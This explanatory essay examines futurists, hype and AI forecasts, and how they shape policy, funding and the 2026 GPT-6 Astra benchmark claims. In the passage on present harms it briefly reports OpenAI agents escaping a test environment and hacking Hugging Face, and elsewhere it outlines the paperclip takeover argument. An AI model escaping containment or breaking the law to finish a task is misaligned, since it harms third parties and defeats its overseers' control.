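# Futurists and hype in the public debate about AI, and their effect on policy and funding

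## Who makes predictions about AI and who acts on them

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are public claims about what the technology will be able to do, when, and how it will affect work, wealth, politics or human survival. Some come from futurists, people whose public role is to say what technology will do to society, whatever method they use. Others come from company heads, scientists and campaigners. Legislators, investors, grant-makers and journalists must decide how to respond, usually years before anyone can check the claims. Whatley and Agar (2025), two critics of the futurist trade, follow the bibliographer I. F. Clarke in tracing the prediction of new technology to the thirteenth-century monk Roger Bacon, who expected self-propelled vehicles. They describe how institutes and consultancies made it a profession in the twentieth century.

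OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has operated since its founding in 2015 on the prediction that machines will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI under an agreement that made Microsoft the preferred commercial partner for every model OpenAI developed short of AGI (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*).

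### What the terms mean

Mark Gubrud, a graduate student, used the term AGI in a 1997 paper that few people noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s to describe programs that could handle a wide range of problems, unlike the software of the time, which did one task each. Ben Goertzel, who worked with Legg on the book that used the term, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people then considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". Several of the most valuable AI companies now name AGI as their goal, but researchers still disagree on what would count as reaching it.

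Definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed that AGI should match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The team tested for this in ten cognitive domains, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57 per cent. OpenAI's definition concerns performance at work, while the team's tests measure mental abilities regardless of their economic value. Software that did most office jobs better than people but could not form lasting memories might therefore meet OpenAI's definition and fail the tests. Software could also pass the tests by matching a well-educated adult in all ten domains, yet still perform worse than the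 surgeons and engineers whose work OpenAI's definition includes.

Predictions that AGI will arrive by a given year are hard to check without an agreed definition of AGI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that the definition might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*). Unless he settles on a definition, nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether he was right. The definition was also unclear on 3 September 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched the model GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to the era of AGI. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, on whose intelligence test the model had just set a record, wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. In Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), a columnist suggests that the two sides meant different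 things by AGI. Some people mean a system that does well-specified tasks under human supervision, others mean one that can work alone, and others mean one that surpasses everybody. The columnist thinks Brockman very probably meant the supervised kind.

Companies have had to deal with the same vagueness in their contracts. When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information that Kahn cites. This test measures earnings rather than intelligence. The companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, according to 虎嗅's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

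Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though some writers reserve the word for a machine smarter than all humans combined. The journalist Jesse Singal, who is worried about AI, uses the word in *Will AI Kill You?* but concedes that it has no precise definition. In casual conversation, people often confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggested to Musser that the two could be distinguished by treating breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were broad but not very good. A US executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", but for now leaves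 the legal definition unchanged.

Long-term risk, or existential risk, is the possibility that future, more capable AI causes catastrophe, up to human extinction. The usual argument is that a system much more capable than people, pursuing a goal its makers specified badly, might take the resources it needed and remove whatever stood in its way, even without malice. The standard example is a machine told to make paperclips that converts the whole universe, people included, into paperclips. The label "long-term" can mislead because some who warn of the danger expect it soon. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent, according to an essay in Prospect. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom).

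Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, faked intimate images and privacy violations. The essayist in Prospect adds intellectual property theft, data centres' energy use and job displacement. Investigators can document these harms case by case, which nobody can do for an extinction. But the two categories can overlap. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. That was a present harm, and Singal also reads it as a low-stakes instance of the paperclip problem, because the agents broke the law in single-minded pursuit of an assigned task.

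### The people who predict

In 1999 the American computer scientist Ray Kurzweil forecast AGI for 2029, and he expects the "singularity", his word for the merging of human and machine, by about 2045 (Orf, *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, 2026). He grants that AI may cause unemployment but thinks the gains will outweigh the losses. He also has a commercial tie to the future he predicts, as an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on connecting brains to computers (Fortune, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026). By contrast, the futurist and philosopher Nick Bostrom explains at length in *Superintelligence* (2014) how a machine more capable than its makers might escape their control, and people who fear that outcome still use the book as their starting point.

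Company heads know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, and they have products to sell. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and around the same time told Bloomberg News that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*, a short news item on the games site Attack of the Fanboy, reports that OpenAI's chief rival, Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, has told the US government to expect systems that match or exceed top human experts as early as late 2026 or early 2027. Both men have also called for slower frontier development.

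Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of AI ending the world irresponsible. He told CBS News in September 2026 that there is "0% chance" the world will end in 2030. That is also a prediction, and Huang has a stake in it because full-speed AI development sells more Nvidia chips, as Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*. Hong adds that tighter security against rogue agents would also sell chips.

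Geoffrey Hinton is the best known of the scientists who warn about AI. He won a Nobel prize for his work in developing it and resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about its dangers. On the BBC programme Newsnight in September 2026, he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Bengio, who like Hinton pioneered deep learning, the method behind today's systems, has also become a prominent voice for caution. Neither man heads a company that sells AI, so they are harder to accuse of salesmanship. However, their skill at building neural networks does not make them skilled at predicting how companies and governments will use them.

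Professional forecasters limit themselves to claims that others can check later, stating that an event will happen by a certain date or giving its probability. Many answer questions on public platforms such as Metaculus, and their main credential is their record on questions that have already been settled. Professional futurists, who advise companies on "strategic foresight", follow looser rules, and most would say they make no predictions. Whatley and Agar found a bold claim in the 2022 trends report of one such firm, the Future Today Institute, that synthetic biology would make ageing treatable, with no date attached. When they asked about earlier reports, a spokesperson said the firm no longer made them available.

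Campaigners attach demands to their predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, argues that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity and wants an international agreement to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this case in their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, by contrast, promises abundance through faster technological development and casts regulators as obstacles in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared MIRI's and Andreessen's texts with one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group that concentrates on present harms. They concluded that each camp narrows the options that governments consider. MIRI's allies push for central control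 and Andreessen's reject regulation, while some critical scholars come to see reform as futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that comparing one text from each camp gives only a snapshot.

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, reject the question of whether AI will save humanity or destroy it. Critics like them argue that asking it means accepting the industry's own account of how powerful its products are. Bender has complained about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where industry insiders get a credulous hearing whether they promise or warn, while outside critics are ignored or included only as sceptics. Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, who have long studied AI, make a narrower criticism. They accept that superintelligence is a reasonable thing to ask about but doubt that current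 systems show it is near.

### The people who have to decide

Legislators must decide whether to regulate AI systems that nobody has built yet. Early rules may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave the public unprotected, a problem specialists call the evidence dilemma. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at a G20 event in September 2026 that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone, while the US senator Bernie Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence in advance. Huang has better access to policymakers, at least for now. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes him as influential with the Trump administration.

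Public research funders choose which problems to pay for long before they know which will matter. National strategies tend to assume an answer. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite work by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments treat AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions lock governments in, because investments are expected to produce returns and promises are expected to be kept. Whatley and Agar object that money spent on questionable projects such as superintelligence is not spent on schools or public health.

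Investors in AI rely on forecasts because they must pay now for profits that may come late or never. In March 2026 Kahn reported that OpenAI had told investors it had $13 billion in revenue the previous year but still burned $8 billion in cash, and that it did not expect to break even before 2030. Whatley and Agar think that fear of missing out drives much of the investment, especially among people who regret not having bought Nvidia shares in 2022.

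Philanthropists face a hard choice between addressing harms that people suffer today and preventing a catastrophe that may never come. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to bring explicit reasoning to charitable giving, has taken the possibility of catastrophe seriously. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, predictions of doom influence the movement's funding priorities.

Journalists have to decide quickly whom to believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Singal describes the surge of coverage that followed as the real tipping point in public discussion. The essayist in Prospect was dismayed at how few reporters asked where the claims came from, since most assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

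### Three disputed claims

People who want early action often justify it with an expert's prediction. They argue that a prudent government should respond if the people building a technology give it a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that nobody can demand ordinary evidence of an event that has no precedent. Opponents reply that an estimate is not a measurement, even when it comes from a well-informed person. No scientific model can yet establish whether the risk of extinction is zero, 5 per cent or 10 per cent, which weakens Huang's figure as much as Hubinger's. Whatley and Agar add that, according to psychological research, people who imagine an event in vivid detail come to think it more likely, so a well-told story can raise confidence without adding any facts. The dispute is about whether a prediction offers more than its author's conviction, such as a mechanism that others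 can inspect or a record of earlier success.

Warnings about long-term risk also attract two charges, each of which needs its own evidence. The first, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes that if regulation addresses "a future fantasy", then "we lose sight of where the real power lies". The second is that fear helps companies sell their products, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Huang made a version of this charge at a Goldman Sachs conference, where he said that the cybersecurity industry was about to launch products and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slower pace fit this charge poorly, since a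 slowdown would delay their own products. They might still benefit from rules that burdened smaller rivals more, but a warning can be true even if its author profits from it.

The remaining dispute is about campaigning itself. Huang wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy. The computer scientist Cal Newport has traced the alarm to the habits of the rationalists, a movement for clearer thinking that Yudkowsky also founded and whose members take explosive AI progress for granted. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes, answers that a group's oddness is no reason to discount its claims. Oldenburg and Papyshev raise the more serious objection that prominent proponents of long-term risk favour government by experts and give wider democratic debate a smaller place. But if speculation about the future disqualified a campaign, it would disqualify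 Andreessen's as well as MIRI's, because his case against regulation rests on a prediction of abundance that nobody can check yet either.

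## What hype is, and how it differs from a forecast, a scenario and a warning

People who argue about AI predictions often read the same sentence as different kinds of claim. One reader treats a story about 2027 as a forecast and looks for missed dates, while another treats it as an exercise in imagination and thinks the dates don't matter. The fair way to test a statement depends on what the speaker was claiming.

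### Six kinds of claim about the future

A forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, or with a stated probability, so that others can check it later. In early 2026 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told the financier Larry Fink that AI smarter than any human might exist "by the end of this year" and "no later than next year", in a recording that Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, later replayed. The deadline is the end of 2027. The event is less clear, because Musk did not say at which tasks the machine would have to beat which people. When a forecast gives a probability, one outcome is not enough to check it. If an event that a forecaster called 10 per cent likely happens, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong. Judging the forecaster fairly takes many such forecasts, about one in ten of which should come true.

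A trend extrapolation extends a series of past measurements into the future. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto did this half in jest in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, using scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent, and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent three months later. If the line continued, he wrote, AI would saturate the test by the end of the year. Adding another 7.4 points every three months gives about 23 per cent by the end of December, whereas multiplying by 18 every three months passes 100 per cent by October. Both curves fit the two measurements equally well. Later measurements can show that an extrapolation was wrong, but a critic can also object sooner by asking why whatever drove the past gains should continue.

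A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, meant to aid thinking rather than to predict the most likely outcome. The best known in the AI debate is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence, and it has two endings, one in which the machines kill humanity and one in which a slowdown keeps them under human control. A story this long is very unlikely to come true as written. If it has ten turns, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 per cent. One wrong turn therefore doesn't refute a scenario, though an impossible step does. Kokotajlo and his co-authors made theirs look more like a forecast by calling it their best guess and putting a year in the title, which gave readers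 some reason to hold them to its dates.

The paperclip machine is a thought experiment. Nobody expects such a machine to exist, so only a flaw in the argument could refute it, not an event. Some critics say that a machine clever enough to take over the universe would also understand that nobody wanted it full of paperclips. Defenders answer that the machine might understand this and still pursue the goal it was given.

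Someone who makes a promise undertakes to bring about the future they describe, usually in return for something. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it told customers that they could delegate tasks to the model "with greater confidence". Customers can test this by comparing the model's mistakes with those of earlier models. Readers cannot test the abundance that Marc Andreessen promises in his manifesto in the same way, because he gives no date or measure for it.

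A warning is a claim that something bad will or may happen unless people act. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter, signed by more than 27,000 people, calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Warnings are hard to check because if a government acts and no disaster follows, the warning may have been either correct or needless. Critics can still test the factual claims behind a warning, such as the letter's claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

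### How scholars define hype

Any of these claims can be hype, but scholars disagree about what makes it so. In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, the philosopher Placani (2024) defines hype as misrepresenting and over-inflating what AI can do and how well it performs. Her main concern is people who attribute human qualities to machines, as OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever did in 2022 when he suggested that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Another of her examples is a study of 195 patients' questions, in which health professionals rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against less than 5 per cent of physicians'. The ratings describe how the answers read, and it is an exaggeration to conclude from them that the chatbot feels empathy.

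Placani's definition suits claims about existing systems, because anyone can compare the claim with the system. It is less helpful for claims about 2030, which nobody can check yet, but legislators and investors must often judge claims of that kind.

Researchers in hype studies, a young field of social science, focus on the future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes hype as overpromising that makes people believe a window of opportunity is about to close, so they act before they can check the promises. The paper calls promises of AGI "deep hype" because they concern a future so distant and vague that nobody can verify them now, which lets the excitement last for years. *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec, 2025) defines hype more broadly, to also include collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion.

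The hype-studies account explains the sense of urgency, which Placani's definition leaves out, but it is harder to apply to a particular speaker. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025), in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, contrast hype, which aims to attract attention, funding and clients, with scenarios, which aim to improve people's understanding of the future. They insist that hype is never accidental and that the people who spread it do not care whether it is true. They point to start-up manuals that encourage founders to overstate their technology. But many people who exaggerate AI's prospects believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. Deep hype poses a further problem, because if nobody can verify a promise of AGI today, critics cannot yet show that it will fail.

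In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher of science Intemann (2020) notes that scientists always go beyond their evidence when they generalise or predict. She argues that exaggeration becomes hype only when it is inappropriate, which depends on value judgments about what a communication is for and how much evidence is enough. Enthusiasm is more appropriate in a grant proposal that experts will read than in a statement to the public. The amount of evidence needed depends on the harm an error would do. In 2020 several world leaders praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 on the strength of studies with fewer than forty patients each. Patients with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, who needed the drug, then faced shortages.

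Intemann also recognises implicit hype, in which a speaker says nothing false but leaves out facts the audience needs. She reserves "hype" for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated dangers "alarmism". Her example of a hard case is that of Patricia Hunt, a biologist who warned about the plastic ingredient BPA after seeing chromosome damage in mice. There was little evidence that BPA harmed people, but manufacturers were using it in baby bottles, and Hunt preferred to risk a false alarm rather than stay silent about a possible danger.

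### A working definition

For judging public claims about AI, the most useful definition combines parts of all three accounts. Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence available at the time and that attracts attention, money or support. Judging a claim by the evidence available at the time separates hype from error. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A forecaster who then gave a one-in-ten chance of a score above 50 per cent by September would have been surprised by Astra, but the forecast would not have been hype. Someone who announced in July, from two measurements, that AI was certain to saturate the test within six months might have looked right by September. The claim would still have been hype, because two measurements could not support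 certainty.

Every prediction goes beyond the evidence, as Intemann observes, but we can still distinguish forecasts from hype by comparing the confidence a speaker expresses with the confidence the evidence supports. "AI may do this within ten years" can be a modest claim even when the evidence is weak, whereas "AI will certainly do this within two" needs much stronger evidence. People will still disagree about how much evidence is enough, and Intemann is right that their values affect the answer. But they can at least argue specifically about which evidence existed and how certain the speaker claimed to be.

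The second half of the definition leaves out private mistakes, which mislead nobody else. It also does not depend on motive, so an honest enthusiast and a cynical salesman can both produce hype. Unlike Intemann's, the definition covers exaggerated dangers as well as exaggerated benefits, because a legislator who hears a promise from one witness and a warning from the next needs one standard for both. The drawback is that "hype" sounds like an accusation of bad faith, even when it isn't one.

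Ambiguous words make the definition harder to apply, because a speaker can exaggerate without saying anything strictly false. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how AI researchers give everyday words narrow technical meanings. In an influential paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, "reasoning" meant that a model wrote intermediate text before its answer. The paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting". The speaker benefits from the everyday meaning and can retreat to the technical one when challenged. A fair judge should therefore assess a claim as its intended audience was likely to understand it.

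### Criti-hype, and warnings that are hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term criti-hype in 2021 for criticism that takes a technology's advertised powers for granted and warns against them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives the example of US senator Jeff Merkley, who was concerned that emotion-recognition systems could help governments spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. His concern assumed that the systems work. Restrictions based on that concern would not protect job applicants or criminal suspects whom such a system had misjudged, and the warning would support the manufacturers' claim that software can read emotions.

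*Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design's journal UMBAU, applies Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to the 2023 pause letter. The essayist thinks that journalists inflated the industry's claims by repeating the letter uncritically, and that a machine takeover makes a more exciting story than the struggle for housing or a living wage. The criticism has some force against the letter's statement about human-competitive systems, because the makers of those systems were making similar claims. It has less force against the letter's questions, such as whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", because a question cannot be false and this one is about future systems rather than what GPT-4 could do.

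Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on where its author got the evidence. Someone who warns about AI agents by citing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relying on an event that OpenAI had no reason to advertise, while someone who cites only a company's launch post may be repeating the company's advertising. A warning can also be hype without being criti-hype, if its author exaggerates a danger that no company has boasted of.

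### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), proposes testing a claim about an AI system by asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. It applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions that PhD-level experts answer correctly 65 per cent of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, weaker evidence about other sciences, and little evidence of general graduate-level reasoning.

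On 3 September 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, or reaches the top of its scale, with a score of 99.9 per cent. Greg Brockman made a much larger claim that day when he spoke of the era of AGI.

The test measures how efficiently a system learns a new game. Under the rules The Decoder described in March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares the AI with the second-best of ten first-time human players. For each level, it divides the number of actions the person needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, capping the score at 100 per cent. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. An AI that needed 26 per cent more actions than the person on every level would score about 63 per cent.

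Astra's result also depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of about $26,000, with the Standard harness, which is provider-neutral and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent, for about $19,000, with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points better than its best result with the standard harness.

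So the claim that Astra saturates the test is true only when Astra uses the adapter. Critics of the higher figure can point to ARC Prize's original policy. In March it kept custom-built harnesses off the official leaderboard, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the engineers'. With a hand-made harness, an earlier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one in one test. But OpenAI's adapter manages memory and contains no strategy for particular games, so the company can reasonably treat it as part of its product.

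The evidence therefore supports the saturation claim as long as the speaker names the harness. OpenAI's launch post does not name it when giving the 99.9 per cent figure, which is a mild case of Intemann's implicit hype. The omission became more serious as the figure spread. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 scored on the standard harness, implying a nearly thirteenfold gain. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7 against 7.8, gives an eightfold gain. Constantin admits that her own outlet, The Next Web, published the misleading comparison, presumably without meaning to deceive anyone. The mistake was avoidable, since Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both scores on launch day and explained the difference.

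Brockman's claim matches the evidence much less well. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", and the last three words limit his statement to the games. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that the foundation regards ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments and says that saturating it does not prove AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which the games do not measure. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work. On the evidence available that day, Brockman's statement was hype. He may have had a looser meaning of AGI in mind, but his audience could not know that.

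### When a dismissal goes too far

Claims that AI can do very little should face the same test. The UMBAU essayist dismisses ChatGPT as "a text generator" that has no idea what it is doing, and other sceptics say that such systems are "only autocomplete". The phrase is a fair simplification of how a language model learns, which is largely by predicting the next word of a text. But it can also mean that the model will never do anything that requires more than predicting words. That claim needs evidence about the model's performance, which a description of its training does not supply.

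In March 2026 a sceptic could at least have pointed to scores below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. By September, ARC Prize had observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact shorthand and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Saying "only autocomplete" to mean that the machine cannot learn something new now goes beyond the evidence, and because the phrase also attracts attention and support, it is hype by the working definition.

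*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, by the long-time critic Marcus (2026), shows how a sceptic can avoid this. Marcus called the system impressive and a genuine advance, but denied that its success proved AGI. He also said he suspected it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and that the robustness of its abilities was still unknown. His prediction may turn out to be wrong, but he made its uncertainty clear.

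### Two hard cases

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton gave this advice: "People should stop training radiologists now." He also made a forecast, saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists "within five years", then adding that it might take ten.

Hinton evidently believed his 2016 remark about radiologists, but it was hype because it went beyond the evidence. The fact that hospitals still need radiologists today would not be enough to make it hype. The evidence in 2016 came mainly from contests in which neural networks sorted photographs into categories about as accurately as people. Nobody had tested a network on the whole of a radiologist's job, which includes choosing the right scan and advising other doctors. Hinton could reasonably have forecast that networks would probably read some kinds of scan as well as specialists within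 a decade. Calling the outcome "completely obvious" was unjustified, especially in support of advice that could have left hospitals short of doctors who take many years to train.

Dario Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in March 2025. He said the world was not far from AI "writing 90 percent of the code", adding "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He also said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, which people leave out when they quote him as predicting the end of programmers.

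Amodei's statement is closer to a forecast than Hinton's, since it has a number and a period that ended in September 2025. But "the code" could mean the code at Anthropic, at AI companies generally or in the whole world, and the verdict would depend on which he meant. Publicly reported shares were far below 90 per cent. In October 2024 Google, one of the most advanced software companies, said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. As a claim about all software, the forecast was hype, and it drew attention to a kind of product that Anthropic had begun to sell.

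The forecast is harder to classify as a claim about Anthropic's own code, because Amodei could see data that his listeners could not. The working definition therefore has to settle whose evidence counts. If private evidence were enough, any company head could answer a charge of hype by hinting at unreleased systems. Counting only the evidence that the speaker shares is fairer to people deciding whether to rely on a claim. Under that rule, even the narrower claim about Anthropic's code went beyond the evidence, and Amodei could have corrected this by saying how much of that code the company's models were already writing.

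## How a prediction can change what happens

A prediction about people can change what they do, and so affect whether it comes true. If enough customers believe a prediction that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings and the bank does fail. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling. A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of traffic jams persuades so many drivers to stay at home that the roads stay clear.

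Predictions about technology can make themselves more or less likely to come true, because people decide what to build partly by what they expect to succeed. Even fiction can have this effect. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) recalls that H. G. Wells imagined a bomb based on atomic science in a 1914 novel. Ten years later, Wells said in an interview that the new physics might take centuries to produce anything concrete. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933, while fleeing Germany. According to Audétat, it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that someone had to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis did. The first atomic bombs were dropped 21 years after the interview, much sooner than Wells had suggested, and his novel may have contributed to their development.

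### How promises become obligations

The sociology of expectations is the study of how shared beliefs about a technology's future affect its development. In this field, an "expectation" is a belief that people act on before anyone has confirmed it. The field's central idea, that promises turn into requirements, comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993).

A promise begins to change what happens when it attracts allies. Brown and Michael (2003) explain in *A Sociology of Expectations* that a new technology has no satisfied customers to point to, so its promoters depend on expectations to keep investment coming until they can show that it is useful. Scientists make promises too. Audétat describes Ulrike Felt's study of how newspapers covered high-temperature superconductors, a celebrated discovery in physics, in the late 1980s. The field was short of money, and American universities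 needed public support. The American press ran stories about technological dreams and competition with Japan, while newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria kept mostly to technical details. Felt concluded that physicists could use such publicity as a bargaining tool when they competed for funds.

Investors accept promises of this kind because they cannot calculate how a new technology will do. The sociologist Jens Beckert calls the beliefs they act on "fictional expectations". He means that investors and managers behave as if a particular story about the future were true, much as readers go along with a novel, not that the beliefs are false. The story must be believable to have this effect. Beckert notes that speakers often point to an earlier success in another field as proof that people can do what once seemed impossible.

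Once promoters receive funding, they have to deliver results to their backers. Van Lente and Arie Rip wrote in 1998 that a technical option can become a promise, then a requirement, and then "a necessity for technologists to work on". Companies may even write a prediction into a contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they made the arrival of AGI a condition in their agreement.

Obligations then become targets, and rivals copy them. Van Lente gives the example of the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. In such a race, a manager who doubts the technology may still invest in it for fear that a competitor is right, and the competitor then takes that spending as a further sign that the technology is real. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises can make a new technology seem necessary. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science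 and technology*, add that expectations can become hard to reverse, sometimes quickly.

Missed targets bring disappointment. Audétat writes that promoters eventually have to show some concrete result, though it may be far from what they promised as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. Bold promises about gene therapy collapsed in 2000, and enthusiasm and money went elsewhere. Promoters rarely have to answer for such failures, although a court did convict managers of the blood-testing company Theranos of fraud.

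Audétat also describes cases that do not follow this sequence. Some projects produce results but still lose their funding, because venture capitalists find them dull or because they threaten established interests. Others keep receiving money without ever delivering results. He attributes part of the difference to popularity, since backers find a promise more compelling when the public is already talking about it. AGI, which still has no agreed definition, could become another promise that attracts funding but is never fulfilled.

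### Moore's law

The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction is Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, on a computer chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number manufacturers could economically fit on a chip had doubled in each of the previous four years. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* reports that he projected 65,000 transistors per chip by 1975, which meant doubling every year from about 64. In 1975 Moore, by then head of Intel, said that the industry had met the projection. He also reduced the expected rate to one doubling every two years.

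Disco and van der Meulen (2009) explain how people in the industry helped make the prediction come true. Laboratories planned their work around it and worked harder whenever they seemed likely to fall short. Firms used it to decide whether to develop products, such as calculators and compact disc players, that needed chips of the predicted capacity. Governments offered subsidies to keep their national industries on schedule.

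According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Gordon Moore designed his law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat other firms. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment. An equipment maker has little reason to spend years on a machine for smaller transistors unless it expects chipmakers to want one, and chipmakers cannot plan smaller transistors unless they expect the machine to exist. If both believe in the same date, both can go ahead. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international "roadmaps" that fixed the direction and pace of development. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports that Moore later said the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry".

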